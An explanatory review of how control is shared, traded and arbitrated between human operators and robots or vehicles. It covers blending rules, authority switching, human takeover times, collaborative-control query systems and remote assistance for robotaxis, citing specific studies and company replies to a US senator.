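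Operators can also influence the weighting between their input and the machine's through the force they apply. *Context-Aware Adaptive Shared Control for Magnetically-Driven Bimanual Dexterous Micromanipulation* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for steering a four-millimetre magnetic robot through a model of blood vessels. A neural network sets the weighting from microscope images, the distance to the vessel walls and how tightly the operator grips the controls. In tests with eight people, the system reduced collisions by up to 76.6 per cent compared with fixed weights and abrupt switching.

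The designers limited the machine's share to 90 per cent so that the operator would always keep some control. At that limit, however, the operator cannot override the machine. If the operator pushes fully left and the machine steers fully right, the robot moves right at 80 per cent of full command. The force that guides the operator's hand towards the machine's path also weakens as the machine's share grows.

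### Showing the operator what the software has inferred

Force feedback lets operators feel the machine pushing, but they may not know which goal it is pushing towards. If two goals lie in nearly the same direction, an efficient movement towards either looks the same. In *Legible Shared Autonomy*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) address this by having the robot choose movements that distinguish its inferred goal from the alternatives. For example, an arm might swing a little further left than necessary to show that it is heading for the left of two boxes.

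Liu and colleagues also make the operator's share of control depend on both the software's confidence in its inferred goal and the robot's distance from that goal. The operator starts with a share of 60 per cent, which falls towards 20 per cent only if the software gives the goal a probability above 0.6 and the robot is getting close to it. With a probability of 0.9 and a remaining distance of 30 per cent of the workspace's size, the operator's share is about 39 per cent. They describe the low-confidence setting as full user control, but with these values the machine still has a 40 per cent share.

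Twenty people tried the method in a simulation with two goals close together. Halfway through each attempt, the experimenters paused it and asked which goal the robot had inferred. With ordinary assistance, people answered correctly 54 per cent of the time, hardly better than guessing. With moderately exaggerated movements, they were right 96 per cent of the time, and with stronger exaggeration 99 per cent. Some people disliked the stronger version because it seemed too assertive.

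In a second study, 15 people controlled a real robot arm. The clearer movements reduced their joystick effort by 27 per cent but made the task 12 per cent slower. A vehicle would also need enough safe ground to make a detour for clarity. Liu and colleagues did not test what happens when the software is confident and wrong. A clear movement might help the operator notice the mistake sooner, but the operator would also have the smallest share of control then.

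When the operator releases the joystick, the robot takes full control, whatever its confidence. This is convenient for an operator who wants to rest after seeing that the robot has correctly inferred their intent. A remote vehicle would need another way to detect a lost connection, because a broken radio link and a released joystick can both produce an input of zero.

### Blending with a large pretrained policy

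The methods described so far need a list of goals or a planner that can rate paths. Vision-language-action models, large neural networks trained to turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements, provide neither by default. They produce an action, which may be unsuitable if the scene differs from their training. *SAPS* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) blends the operator's command with the model's final action, without retraining the model or changing how it works.

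They compared three rules for combining the inputs. One gave the operator and the model equal shares, and another gave the operator complete control. The third set the model's share by how closely the two commands agreed in direction. All three applied only while the operator was moving the controls, and the model acted alone the rest of the time. Fourteen people tried them in simulation and thirteen on a real arm, with these success rates:

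| Method | Simulation | Real arm |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| Operator alone | 44.0% | 34.5% |
| Equal shares | 44.0% | 64.3% |
| Shares based on agreement | 75.0% | 67.2% |
| Operator takes over completely | 65.5% | 77.4% |

The combination can clearly outperform either party alone, even with a model that almost always fails on its own. People actively controlled the arm less than half the time with each blended method. In simulation, though, giving the operator and the model equal shares of control was no more successful than leaving the operator in sole control. One task required the operator to keep moving in the opposite direction to the model, and opposing commands largely cancel out when the shares are equal.

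The agreement-based rule avoids this by giving the operator almost all the control when the commands are opposed, but it would not reliably solve the boulder problem on a vehicle. The model's share of control is 1 / (1 + e^(−6 cos θ)), where θ is the angle between the two commands. If the operator steers 20 degrees left and the model 20 degrees right, both commands point mostly forwards, so they count as agreeing and the model gets 99 per cent of the control. The vehicle passes safely on the right, against the operator's choice. If they each steer 45 degrees instead, the commands are at right angles, the shares are equal and the vehicle drives straight ahead, towards the boulder.

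Some actions cannot be averaged. A gripper has to open or close, just as a vehicle has to be in forward or reverse. Zhou and colleagues therefore handled the gripper separately. On the real arm, once the operator had opened or closed the gripper, the model could not reverse the change for five seconds.

On the real arm, complete takeover had the highest success rate and received six of the thirteen first-place votes. Equal shares received four and the agreement-based rule three. Nobody ranked working without the model first. The study is small and involved no vehicles, but it suggests that people may value a machine that works alone much of the time and stops contributing altogether when they step in.

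## Switching control and who may switch it

When the operator and the onboard software take turns controlling the vehicle instead of blending their commands, the arbitration rule must specify whose commands the vehicle follows and when control switches.

Suppose a search robot is driving itself down a corridor when shiny walls begin to corrupt its laser readings. A trade of control starts with a trigger, which is any sign that a switch may be needed, such as the robot slowing to a crawl. The robot may then offer control and wait for an answer, or the operator may seize it by pressing a button. During the transition, the motors stop following one source of commands and start following the other. If the operator is holding the joystick to one side at that moment, the robot will swerve unless the software ignores the joystick until it is centred. Finally, a confirmation ensures that the operator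 knows who is driving.

*Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) compares several kinds of trigger that the software can use to switch control. A critical event, such as an engine failure, is the simplest to program, but it is a poor indicator of how busy a particular operator is. Triggers based on measurements such as heart rate or pupil size adapt to the individual, but they detect overload only once it has begun, and some operators dislike constant monitoring. A model of the operator's performance could predict overload if it is accurate.

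### Three rules for who may switch

Under a human-initiative rule, only the operator may switch control modes. *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems* (2021) describes one such robot, whose operator can change between teleoperation and autonomy at any time with a joypad button. The rule is easy to understand, but it relies on the operator noticing that a switch is needed. The engineer William Rouse pointed out in 1988 that people who most need help from automation have the least attention to spare for requesting it.

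Under a machine-initiative rule, only the software may switch control between itself and the operator. It can take over from an operator who is overloaded or has lost the radio link. But if the software might switch at the wrong time, the operator has to monitor it, which adds to the workload that the switching was meant to reduce.

Under a mixed-initiative rule, either the operator or the onboard software can switch control. Each can then make up for the other's inattention or error, but they can also undo each other's decisions.

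No single rule for switching control worked best in all the laboratory experiments that Inagaki reviews. In one, people doing several tasks at once managed resources more efficiently when they decided for themselves when to automate a tracking task. In another, leaving the decision to people was less beneficial when their workload could change abruptly. Tired people were also less likely to turn the automation on, even when they were supposed to.

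### When a switch is worth making

Whoever makes the decision can use the same simple test. Hand control to the human when:

(p_m − p_h) × L > c

Here p_m and p_h are the probabilities that the machine and the human will fail during the next stretch of driving, L is the loss if either does, and c is the loss that switching itself causes. The left side is the loss that switching is expected to avoid.

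Suppose L is 100, c is 4, the machine has an 8 per cent chance of failing and the human has a 2 per cent chance. Switching to the human reduces the expected loss by (0.08 − 0.02) × 100 = 6, which is more than c, so the human should take over. If having only a few seconds to take over raises the human's chance of failing to 5 per cent, the reduction is only 3, which is less than c, so the machine should keep control even though it is still more likely to fail than the human.

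The test must therefore use the human's probability of failure just after the switch. A driver who is very reliable after ten minutes of steering may not be when looking up from a phone. An earlier request could make the switch worthwhile again by giving the person more time.

The test for handing control back is the same with p_m and p_h exchanged. With these values of L and c, neither switch is worthwhile when the two probabilities are within four percentage points of each other, so whoever has control should keep it. This gap prevents small changes in the estimates from causing repeated switches.

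The estimates are the difficult part. A rover with an out-of-focus camera may fail to detect both a rock and the increase in its own chance of failure. The operator may be no better at judging their own fatigue.

### Taking control without consent

A common principle in aviation, known as human-centred automation, is that the human must keep final authority over the machine. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, argue that this should have exceptions. Applied to a driver who fails to brake, their argument has these premises:

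1. Drivers sometimes fail to do what safety requires, because they are distracted, misjudge the situation or have too little time.
2. A computer can sometimes detect both the danger and the driver's failure to respond.
3. A warning prevents the accident only if the driver heeds it in time, which some drivers don't.
4. Automatic braking relies on the same detections as a warning, but does not depend on the driver's response.

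Automatic braking therefore prevents at least as many of these accidents as a warning does. Suppose the computer recognises the danger 95 per cent of the time and the driver's inaction 98 per cent, and that 70 per cent of drivers respond to a warning. If the detections fail independently, as Inagaki and Sheridan assume, a warning prevents about 65 per cent of the accidents (0.95 × 0.98 × 0.7) and automatic braking prevents about 93 per cent (0.95 × 0.98).

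The conclusion that the machine may take authority without consent also depends on the premise that preventing the accident matters more than leaving the driver in command for those few seconds. Inagaki and Sheridan limit their claim to cases where safety is a major factor. Few people would reject the premise when a collision is certain, but the computer can never predict one with certainty.

When the road is safe, a false detection is as likely to cause needless braking as a needless warning, but needless braking is more dangerous because the car behind may hit the vehicle. The formulas also don't account for how often each situation occurs. Suppose that in a million moments of following another car without braking, the driver needs to brake in 100. If the computer falsely detects danger in 0.1 per cent of the safe moments, automatic braking prevents about 28 more collisions than a warning,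 but it also brakes needlessly about 980 times. Whether preventing those collisions justifies the needless braking depends on how hard the vehicle brakes and how closely other traffic follows.

The computer could reduce false detections by waiting for more evidence. Waiting harms automatic braking less than it harms a warning, because a driver needs time to interpret a warning and act on it. This favours letting the computer brake without the driver's consent in the cases where there is least time to ask for it.

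Final human authority also has legal backing. The 1968 Convention on Road Traffic requires drivers to have their vehicles under control in all circumstances, and Inagaki and Sheridan acknowledge that automatic braking is not permissible if the human must always be in control. The law limits what designers may build, but this doesn't rebut the argument about accidents.

Drivers may object to the machine taking over even if it is always right. Inagaki and two colleagues tested this in a driving simulator in which the computer made no errors. Drivers readily accepted automatic braking after they had failed to brake. They were less willing to accept a system that stopped them from changing lanes into the path of a faster car, although it prevented more accidents than a warning did. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people accept a machine that acts when they have failed to, but may resist one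 that blocks something they want to do. They see a possible compromise in a steering wheel that stiffens but that the driver can still turn.

### An engine failure on the runway

In an earlier analysis, Inagaki showed that who should hold authority can change within seconds. If an engine fails during the takeoff run, the pilot has to abandon the takeoff if the aircraft is below a speed called V1 and continue if it is above it. The pilot has only one or two seconds to recognise the alert, judge whether it is correct, decide and begin to slow the aircraft. The alert may be false, and a burst tyre or a bird strike can produce similar symptoms.

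Inagaki used a mathematical model to compare the expected losses when the pilot or the computer has authority to abort a takeoff after a suspected engine failure. Far below V1, the takeoff decision speed, the pilot should have authority. Very close to V1, the computer should have it if the pilot might hesitate over whether the engine has failed. In between, the answer depends on the circumstances. The balance shifts because the probability of human failure rises as time runs out.

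A designer who wanted to leave the decision with the pilot could change the display. An "engine failure" message means "stop" below V1 and "go" above it, so the pilot has to interpret it during the emergency. A display could show "go" or "abort" instead. Inagaki, Takae and Moray tested such improvements and found that decisions were less accurate with them than with trading authority between pilot and computer.

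### Flip-Team and the human who may not step in

The simple inequality treats each switch separately and assumes that the human will take over when it is worthwhile. Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, drop both simplifications. Their method, Flip-Team, plans the switches for a whole task by working backwards from the end. At each step, it calculates the total expected cost of the rest of the task under human control and under software control, including any later switches, and picks the option with the lowest total.

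The human has the higher authority in this model. Control passes from the human to the software only if both call for it. It passes back if both agree, or if the human tries to take over alone and succeeds. The probability that this attempt succeeds, called the override propensity, represents how likely the person is to step in. Trust, fatigue and workload would all affect it, but the model combines them into one number.

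In simplified form, let D be the amount the team would save in future if the human were in control, h the human's cost of calling for a switch, and a the software's cost. Compared with leaving the software in control, the expected savings are:

- p × D − h if the human tries to take over alone, where p is the override propensity
- D − h − a if both agree on a handover

Suppose D is 0.6, h is 0.3 and a is 0.2. If the propensity is 0.7, trying to take over alone saves 0.12 and an agreed handover saves 0.10, so the human should take over alone. If the propensity is 0.3, trying alone loses 0.12 on average, so the software should call for the handover too. Taking over alone can be the best option only if the propensity is at least h / (h + a), which is 0.6 here.

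Banik and Hovakimyan suggest estimating the propensity from how often an operator has stepped in. If the propensity is below the threshold, the designer could alert the operator or make taking over easier. If it is consistently above, the operator may be intervening too much. But a record of interventions doesn't show whether they were justified. An operator might step in often because the software performs badly, in which case the software should be improved.

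They tested Flip-Team on a simulated quadrotor that moved only up and down and had to descend to a target height. No person took part. The "human" was a control formula that corrected errors quickly at a high cost, and the "autonomous agent" was a slower, cheaper one. The override propensity followed a script, starting at 0.3, rising to 0.7 and dropping to 0.4. The average results of 1,000 runs were:

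| Strategy | Total cost | Switches | Time under "human" control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always autonomous | 45.6 | 0 | 0% |
| Always human | 43.2 | 0 | 100% |
| Switch when the error exceeds a fixed limit | 55.3 | 0.92 | 41% |
| Flip-Team | 40.5 | 1.8 | 56% |

Flip-Team's cost was 6 per cent lower than that of constant human control and 11 per cent lower than that of constant autonomy. The paper's conclusion gives figures of 35 and 47 per cent, which its results do not support. The fixed limit did worse than never switching, even though it switched about half as often as Flip-Team. In this model, switching has a higher cost when the aircraft is far from its target, which is when a rule that reacts to large errors brings in the human.

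The test provides very little evidence about real operators. Each run lasted three seconds, and Flip-Team switched almost twice in that time, which would leave a person hardly any time to understand the situation before giving control back. Flip-Team also knew the propensity in advance. In the published policy, the human tries to take over alone early in the run, when the scripted propensity was 0.3, although by the paper's own threshold this should not be worthwhile below 0.6.

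### Chiou's robots and the struggle for control

Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin tested switching rules with people in *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (2019). Operators either drove a small wheeled robot with a joypad or clicked a destination on a map and let the robot drive there. A program called EMICS could switch between these modes. It calculated how fast the robot would ideally be moving towards its destination, subtracted the actual speed and smoothed the difference over time. If the difference stayed large, whoever was driving was making poor progress, so EMICS gave control to the other.

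The first version switched when the smoothed difference exceeded 0.07 metres per second. The researchers chose this limit by replaying earlier drives and looking for the value that best matched when people had switched. With the smoothing they used, a robot that suddenly stopped making progress would cross the limit after about 20 updates. This version switched far too often in a pilot test, so the researchers replaced the sharp limit with a gradual scale. They also added a rule that EMICS must not switch while the robot was reversing, since the driver was probably getting out of a tight spot.

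Sixteen people then drove a simulated robot through a maze-like arena and back. In one area, artificial noise disrupted the robot's laser. In another, the operators had to compare pictures of rotated objects, a task that took priority over driving. Each person drove once with only EMICS allowed to switch control and once with both EMICS and the operator allowed to. The researchers compared these runs with ones in which the same people had done all the switching.

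In a second experiment, twelve people drove a real robot through a corridor and offices to find stuffed animals standing in for disaster victims (a meerkat was alive, a teddy bear dead) and signs marking hazards. They had to sketch what they found on a floor plan. A box missing from the robot's map narrowed one doorway, shiny surfaces disturbed the laser, and one office had a weak wireless signal. The average results of both experiments were:

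| Who could switch | Time | Workload score | Switches | Switches by EMICS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation: operator | 418.5 s | 43.6 | 10.4 | None |
| Simulation: EMICS | 392.3 s | 28.9 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Simulation: either | 374.2 s | 33.2 | 13.6 | 1.3 |
| Real robot: nobody, joypad only | 366.3 s | 38.9 | None | None |
| Real robot: operator | 327.9 s | 25.9 | 9.1 | None |
| Real robot: either | 349.5 s | 29.9 | 15.1 | 3.4 |

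In the simulation, operators finished fastest when either they or EMICS could switch control, and they found the work easier than when they did all the switching. But the runs with only human switching had taken place seven months earlier, so practice may explain part of the improvement. Workload was lowest when only EMICS could switch, apparently because deciding when to switch is itself work.

The advantage did not appear again in the experiment with the real robot. Operators were clearly faster when they did their own switching than when they were restricted to the joypad. When EMICS could switch as well, their average time was between the other two, and the difference from either was not statistically significant. This experiment varied the order of the conditions, so practice is less likely to have distorted the results, but with twelve people it could easily have missed a moderate difference.

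Chiou and colleagues attribute the weaker result mainly to conflict between the operator and EMICS over control. For example, an operator who had sent the robot to the centre of an office might drive closer to a hazard sign to read it. EMICS would still have the centre of the room as the destination, so it would register poor progress and switch to autonomy, and the robot would drive away from the sign. The operator would then switch back. EMICS had to wait a couple of seconds after each switch before switching again, but this delay was too short to prevent the conflict.

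Neither the operator nor EMICS had lasting authority over the switch, because each could reverse the other's decision. Runs in which EMICS switched more often also took longer, possibly because conflicts over control wasted time or because EMICS stepped in more often for operators who were already slow. Many participants said they generally trusted EMICS but felt unable to drive freely, and some considered it unnecessary because the button was easy enough to use.

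The researchers want future versions to predict the operator's goal and explain each switch. They also suggest letting either side refuse a switch, so that an operator could keep control until a manoeuvre is finished. EMICS could then force a switch only in a critical situation, which would give the mixed-initiative rule the tie-breaker it lacked. A simpler remedy for the hazard sign would be to let the operator cancel the old destination before exploring.

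The number of switches also depends on the operator's habits. In the simulation, people who switched often on their own also switched often when EMICS could help. In *Flexible Robotic Control via Co-operation Between an Operator and an AI-Based Control*, Chiou (2017) reports that one operator switched 37 times in a single run, briefly taking over wherever he felt the robot was driving poorly, such as at sharp corners. Operators in these experiments did not finish sooner by switching more, so some of the switches probably achieved little.

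### The time it takes to take over

Takeover time is usually measured from the request to take control until the person begins to steer or brake. The person can reach the controls quickly, but also has to notice the relevant vehicles and obstacles, understand what they mean and predict what will happen next. Someone who takes the wheel before doing this has control of the vehicle but may cause a collision.

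The time available can be very short even for trained people at the controls. According to Inagaki, airline pilots are supposed to start the climb or descent advised by their collision-avoidance system within five seconds, and they get a clear instruction, such as "climb". A remote operator asked to rescue a vehicle may get no instruction and has to work out the problem from delayed camera pictures. If that takes six seconds and the vehicle keeps driving at 50 kilometres per hour, it covers about 83 metres before the operator acts.

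A designer can give the operator more time by requesting the takeover earlier or by having the vehicle slow down when it makes the request. Slowing down also reduces the loss if the takeover fails, so it improves both p_h and L in the inequality. Stopping is better still where it is safe, because the operator can then take as long as necessary.

### Losing track while the machine drives

Operators are worse prepared for a takeover if the software has been driving for a long time. Inagaki lists a decline in manual skill, reduced vigilance and loss of situation awareness among the consequences. When automation seems highly reliable, people may also become complacent and stop checking it. The dispatcher watching several driverless trucks faces all of these risks.

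The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described such effects in 1983 as "ironies of automation". Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then leave people to handle whatever the designers could not automate. The operator loses practice because the software handles the easy cases, but is still expected to take over in the hard ones. Better software hands over control less often, which reduces the number of dangerous takeovers and can make the vehicle safer overall. However, the operator is likely to be less prepared for each takeover, so individual handovers can become more dangerous.

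One remedy is to return control to the operator periodically, even when the software could continue, to keep the person's skills and awareness fresh. However, Scallen, Hancock and Duley found that switching too often disrupted performance in a tracking task that alternated between manual and automatic control every 15, 30 or 60 seconds. In Chiou's experiment with a real robot, control passed between the operator and the software about every 23 seconds on average when either could initiate the switch.

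Keeping the driver's hands on the wheel throughout avoids handovers and might prevent some of these problems, but it could introduce others. The merits are still disputed, and *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) presents a debate about them.

### Confusion about the active mode

A fully alert person can still be wrong about what the machine is doing. Inagaki describes an Airbus A320 that crashed near Strasbourg in the early 1990s. The pilots intended to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, but the computer was in a different mode and was set to descend at 3,300 feet per minute. At an approach speed of 145 knots, 3.3 degrees corresponds to only about 850 feet per minute, so the computer was set to descend nearly four times as fast as the pilots intended. The instruments showed the difference, but the pilots did not notice it.

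In 1994, the pilot of an Airbus A300 approaching Nagoya accidentally commanded the autopilot to abandon the landing and climb. He knew this mode was active and decided to land anyway, but he did not follow the procedure to cancel the command, so the transfer of control back to him was never completed. He pushed the aircraft down while the autopilot countered his input to make it climb, and the aircraft crashed.

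Drivers can be similarly confused even when the mode has not changed. Suppose a driver is using adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, and another car cuts in. If the driver thinks the system has detected the new car when it is still following the old one, neither the driver nor the system will brake. The display therefore has to show which car the system is following, not just that cruise control is on, which the driver already knows.

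Whenever EMICS switched modes, Chiou and colleagues' control station sounded an alarm like the one for an aircraft engine failure, a synthetic voice named the new mode, and a message appeared on the screen. Operators could tell that the mode had changed, but the participants who were trying to read a hazard sign still had to work out why.

More sophisticated triggers make this harder. A vehicle that switches in one situation but not in another that looks almost the same to the operator will sometimes surprise them. Inagaki describes two ways for the operator and the computer to keep track of each other's plans. The operator can tell the computer what they intend to do, which gives both a more accurate picture but adds to the operator's workload. Or the computer can predict the operator's actions from a model, which takes no extra effort from the operator but causes new surprises when the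 model is wrong.

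## When the vehicle asks a human for help

A vehicle can send its operator a question instead of predicting what the operator would do. Fong, who had earlier designed ARCA to carry messages between operators and vehicles, made such questions the basis of collaborative control, which he developed with Charles Thorpe and Charles Baur between about 1999 and 2003. The operator doesn't have to take over the driving, and may only need to look at a picture and answer yes or no. The vehicle's software treats the answer as one source of information among several.

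### From a problem to an answer

The robot first has to detect that it has a problem. In *Collaboration, Dialogue, and Human-Robot Interaction*, Fong, Thorpe and Baur require the robot to recognise its own limits and the person's. It must also be able to keep itself safe without help, since the person may be busy or wrong. In one of their tests, a robot in an office stopped when its sonar detected an obstacle. It sent the operator a camera picture and asked whether it could drive through. The obstacle was a cardboard cat, so the operator said yes and the robot drove on.

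The part of the software that has the problem puts its question in a message, along with any picture or map the person needs. The message also carries a priority, an expiry time, and two numbers for how accurate and how expert the person has to be. The answer is always yes, no or a number. These are some of the questions the robot could ask:

| Question | Accuracy needed | Expertise needed |
|---|---|---|
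| Can I drive through? (with a picture) | 50 | 50 |
| Is this a rock? If you answer yes, I will stay here. (with a picture) | 0 | 50 |
| Stopped due to collision danger. Disable safeguards? | 100 | 0 |
| Stopped due to high temperature. What should the safety level be? | 0 to 100, depending on the situation | 0 |
| My motors are stalled. Can you come over and help? | 0 | 0 |

A required accuracy of 0 means that the robot will accept anyone's answer, and 100 means that a wrong answer could cost it dearly.

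Several parts of the software may need human input at the same time, for example when the robot is low on power and also facing an obstacle. A program called the QueryManager stores their questions in order of priority. When the person signals that they are free, it picks the most urgent question that suits them. It discards expired questions so that the person isn't asked about an obstacle the robot has already passed.

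The QueryManager uses a profile of each person to choose suitable questions for them. A novice has an accuracy of 30 and an expertise of 30, a scientist has 50 and 100, and an expert has 100 for both. If a person must have both the accuracy and the expertise a question requires, a scientist can receive the question about driving through but a novice can't, and only an expert can receive the one about disabling the safeguards. The profile also records how often the person can take questions. Fong and colleagues fixed these values in advance, so whoever writes the profiles decides whose judgement the robot will use, and a novice who answers well still counts as a novice.

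While waiting for an answer, the robot can keep trying to solve the problem itself. If no answer comes, its software may raise the robot's level of autonomy and make the decision, as it would have done without an operator. This isn't possible for every problem; a robot with stalled motors, for example, has to stay where it is until somebody comes.

Fong and colleagues also want the robot to weigh an answer against other evidence if the person may be wrong. Bayes' rule is one way to do this. Suppose the sensors put the chance that a shape ahead is solid at 40 per cent, and the operator answers that it is only grass. If the operator is right 90 per cent of the time, the chance that the shape is solid falls to about 7 per cent:

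(0.4 × 0.1) / (0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9) = 0.07

If the operator is right only 60 per cent of the time, the chance falls to 31 per cent, and the robot would probably do better to make the detour.

This scheme relieves the operator of constant watching, but it works only if the robot can detect when it needs help. A robot that classifies a ditch as a shadow with high confidence will not ask the operator about it. The scheme also makes faults harder to trace. The flow of control changes with the person and the situation, so engineers may be unable to reproduce a failure.

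### Eight volunteers and a robot with questions

In *Robot, asker of questions*, Fong, Thorpe and Baur (2003) watched eight volunteers use the system for about an hour each. None of them knew the system, and only three had driven a robot remotely before. They used a handheld computer to drive a small wheeled robot around a cluttered laboratory, and a small light on the computer blinked whenever the robot had a question. A questionnaire divided the volunteers into novices, who explored the room, and experts, who first had to get the robot through a narrow doorway.

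The researchers fed false sensor readings into the system to make it ask questions, and secretly used a remote emergency stop to stall the motors. While the volunteers worked, the researchers repeatedly asked them why they acted as they did. They wanted to learn how people form habits with such a system, which performance scores would not have shown.

When a simulated rise in temperature stopped the robot, it asked for a new safety limit, and volunteers answered differently. One raised the limit a little and expected the robot to ask again. Another, whom the paper calls Janeway, set it "really high so I won't be bothered again". The request called for a judgement about heat, but Janeway chose the number mostly to avoid interruptions, and no one could have known this from the number alone.

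The questions often arrived together because a cluttered space triggers several safeguards at once. As a volunteer called Picard steered through a narrow passage, the robot asked about the temperature, then whether it could drive through, and then how fast it should go. He became annoyed and ignored them until the robot would not move without an answer. The robot also kept asking the same question about power, because its battery voltage dips when it turns on the spot, and one volunteer began to treat the blinking light like spam.

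Other questions expired before anyone noticed them. Three volunteers realised that questions were disappearing and looked at the log when the researchers reminded them of it, but they rarely opened it again. A more noticeable signal might have caught their attention, but interruptions also cause mistakes, particularly when someone is steering.

Some volunteers misunderstood who was in charge. One assumed that a new command would cancel the old questions, and was confused when the robot still didn't move. After the motors stalled, he said that "the robot seems to decide how to use me". Fong and colleagues reply that the robot keeps control of the dialogue only when it can't function, but concede that this condition is open to interpretation and that some cases would need an arbitration rule.

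Fong and colleagues concluded that human help is a limited resource. Novices said the questions helped them understand the robot's problems. Experts grew tired of answering but still found that the questions kept them aware of what the system was doing. The study had eight participants and no comparison with ordinary teleoperation, so it is much better evidence about how people react to questions than about whether the questions improve the driving. Fong and colleagues called for controlled experiments to measure that.

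### How many vehicles one person can serve

Questions from vehicles are more valuable when one person supervises several, because that person can turn to whichever one needs help. Fong and colleagues tried this outdoors with two robots on reconnaissance. The QueryManager ranked the questions from both robots, so the operator did not have to watch them at the same time. Fong and colleagues did not determine how far the approach would scale.

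A common estimate, known as fan-out, uses two times. Neglect time is how long a vehicle can work without attention, and interaction time is how long the operator needs to deal with it once it asks. The number of vehicles one person can serve is then:

N = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If a vehicle runs for nine minutes and then needs one minute of help, one operator can handle at most 9 / 1 + 1 = 10 vehicles, because each takes up one minute of the operator's time in every ten. The interaction time has to include working out what the vehicle's problem is. If that adds 30 seconds, the number falls to seven.

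The estimate holds only if the vehicles take turns. If all ten ask at the same moment, the operator gets to the last one after nine minutes, and the average wait is four and a half. Even if they don't, ten is too many when delays matter. Suppose both times vary randomly around their averages, following exponential distributions, and a vehicle stands still from the moment it asks. A standard queueing calculation then gives an average wait of about two minutes. At any moment, two or three of the ten vehicles are standing still, although the operator is idle 17 per cent of the time. With five vehicles, the average wait drops to about half a minute.

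That calculation also assumes that vehicles run into problems independently, which is often false when a fleet works in one place. Fog, a flooded road or a software fault can shorten the neglect time of every vehicle at once, and each request is likely to take longest to answer under those conditions. An operator can therefore fall far behind within minutes, even after coping easily for months.

### Remote assistance and remote driving

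Robotaxi companies now run help desks of this kind for cars on public roads. Much of the debate about them is over whether the staff advise the cars or drive them. SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines both activities in its standard J3016. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf et al., 2026) starts from those definitions.

Under the standard, remote assistance means that a person elsewhere gives a driverless vehicle information or advice to help it continue its trip when it meets a situation it cannot manage. Remote driving means that a person elsewhere does some or all of the driving in real time, including steering, braking and acceleration. If a delivery van blocks a lane, for example, a remote assistant might confirm that the van is parked and that the car may go around it, and the car would then decide when to go and steer itself.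 A remote driver would steer the car around the van.

Terminology beyond these two definitions is inconsistent. Shi and colleagues found one document in which "remote management" includes remote driving and another in which it covers only activities other than driving. Some actions fit neither definition. Shi and colleagues cite earlier work by Wolf and others that uses "remote intervention" for acts such as ordering a safe stop or releasing a parked vehicle to start its trip. In these cases, the person briefly overrides the onboard software but does not steer.

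They propose drawing the line according to what the vehicle's software does with the information it receives. They describe both the person and the software as sensing, planning and acting, so an engineer can ask where in this sequence the human input enters, which is more useful than asking whether the person holds a steering wheel. If someone draws a path on a screen, and the software checks it and can choose another, the person has contributed to a plan. If the software only follows the path, the person has done the planning, even without touching a steering wheel or pedal.

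### What seven companies told a US senator

On 3 February 2026, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts sent questions about remote staff to seven companies. MLex's *US Senator Markey probes autonomous vehicle companies about remote operators* (2026) quotes his concern that hostile actors who seized an overseas centre might gain "driver-like control of thousands of vehicles". The replies from Aurora (2026) and the six others, which Markey published, describe the following division of work:

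| Company | What remote staff contribute | Can they move the vehicle themselves? |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Answers to questions, suggested paths | Only a stopped car, at 2 mph |
| Tesla | Advice, changes to the path or destination, short nudges | Yes, as a last resort, at up to 10 mph |
| Zoox | Assessment of the scene, suggested paths | No |
| Motional | Approval of the car's plan, or another plan | No |
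| May Mobility | Approval or suggestion of moves outside the car's normal limits | No |
| Nuro | Limited input in unusual situations | No |
| Aurora (trucks) | Information and advice | No |

Waymo's reply, dated 17 February, gives the most detail on how a request works. When a car meets an ambiguous situation, it sends a request, which the system passes to a free agent trained for that type. Agents do not watch particular cars. The car keeps driving itself in the meantime, and Waymo states that the software resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent answers. Those requests resemble the questions that expired in Fong's system, but Waymo presents them as a success. When an agent does answer, the software can use the advice or reject it. Waymo gives the example of a car that delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to ride into that path.

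Waymo's cars may also request help as an additional safeguard when they could confidently proceed without it. This is broader than SAE's definition, which refers to situations the vehicle cannot manage. A request therefore doesn't necessarily show that the software was stuck, and people influence some decisions that the software could have made alone.

The exception in Waymo's reply is a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road. A specially trained agent in the US can prompt the car to move forward at 2 mph, for a short distance and at fixed steering angles, until it is fully on the shoulder. Waymo had never used the tool outside training. It looks closer to remote driving than the agents' other work, because the agent sets the steering angle and starts the movement, which leaves the software little to plan.

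Tesla goes further by letting its staff take direct control once they have exhausted other remedies. The car must be standing still when they begin, and the onboard software must grant access before they can drive it at up to 10 mph. The operator therefore cannot take control by pressing a button, as Chiou's operators could. At 10 mph, a car covers about 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds, so even a modest delay matters when someone is steering it around a pedestrian.

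The other replies describe different ways of protecting the staff's attention. Motional's cars usually stop or crawl before sending a request, and each request includes a proposed plan that the agent may only have to approve. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of Motional's remote interactions in 2022, but that share has fallen to about 6 per cent because the cars have become better at changing lanes and going around obstacles. May Mobility gives its staff a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes of work, while Aurora's staff work 12-hour shifts with breaks.

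### Markey's objections

*Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, criticises all seven companies for refusing to disclose how often their vehicles need help. Waymo treats the figure as a trade secret and argues that a raw count would not be very informative, since the software resolves so many requests itself. That objection is fair, but Waymo could publish the proportion of requests in which a person's answer changed what the car did, which Markey had also asked for.

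The small number of remote staff does not prove that requests for help are rare. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that about 70 Waymo agents are on duty at a time for some 3,000 robotaxis, or one for every 43 cars. If a request occupied an agent for 30 seconds, the fan-out formula would allow each car to ask about once every 21 minutes. Waymo's cars drive more than four million miles a week, which is about 340 miles for every hour that an agent is on duty. At 30 seconds per request, the agents could in principle answer one for every three miles or so of driving, though they are probably far less busy than that.

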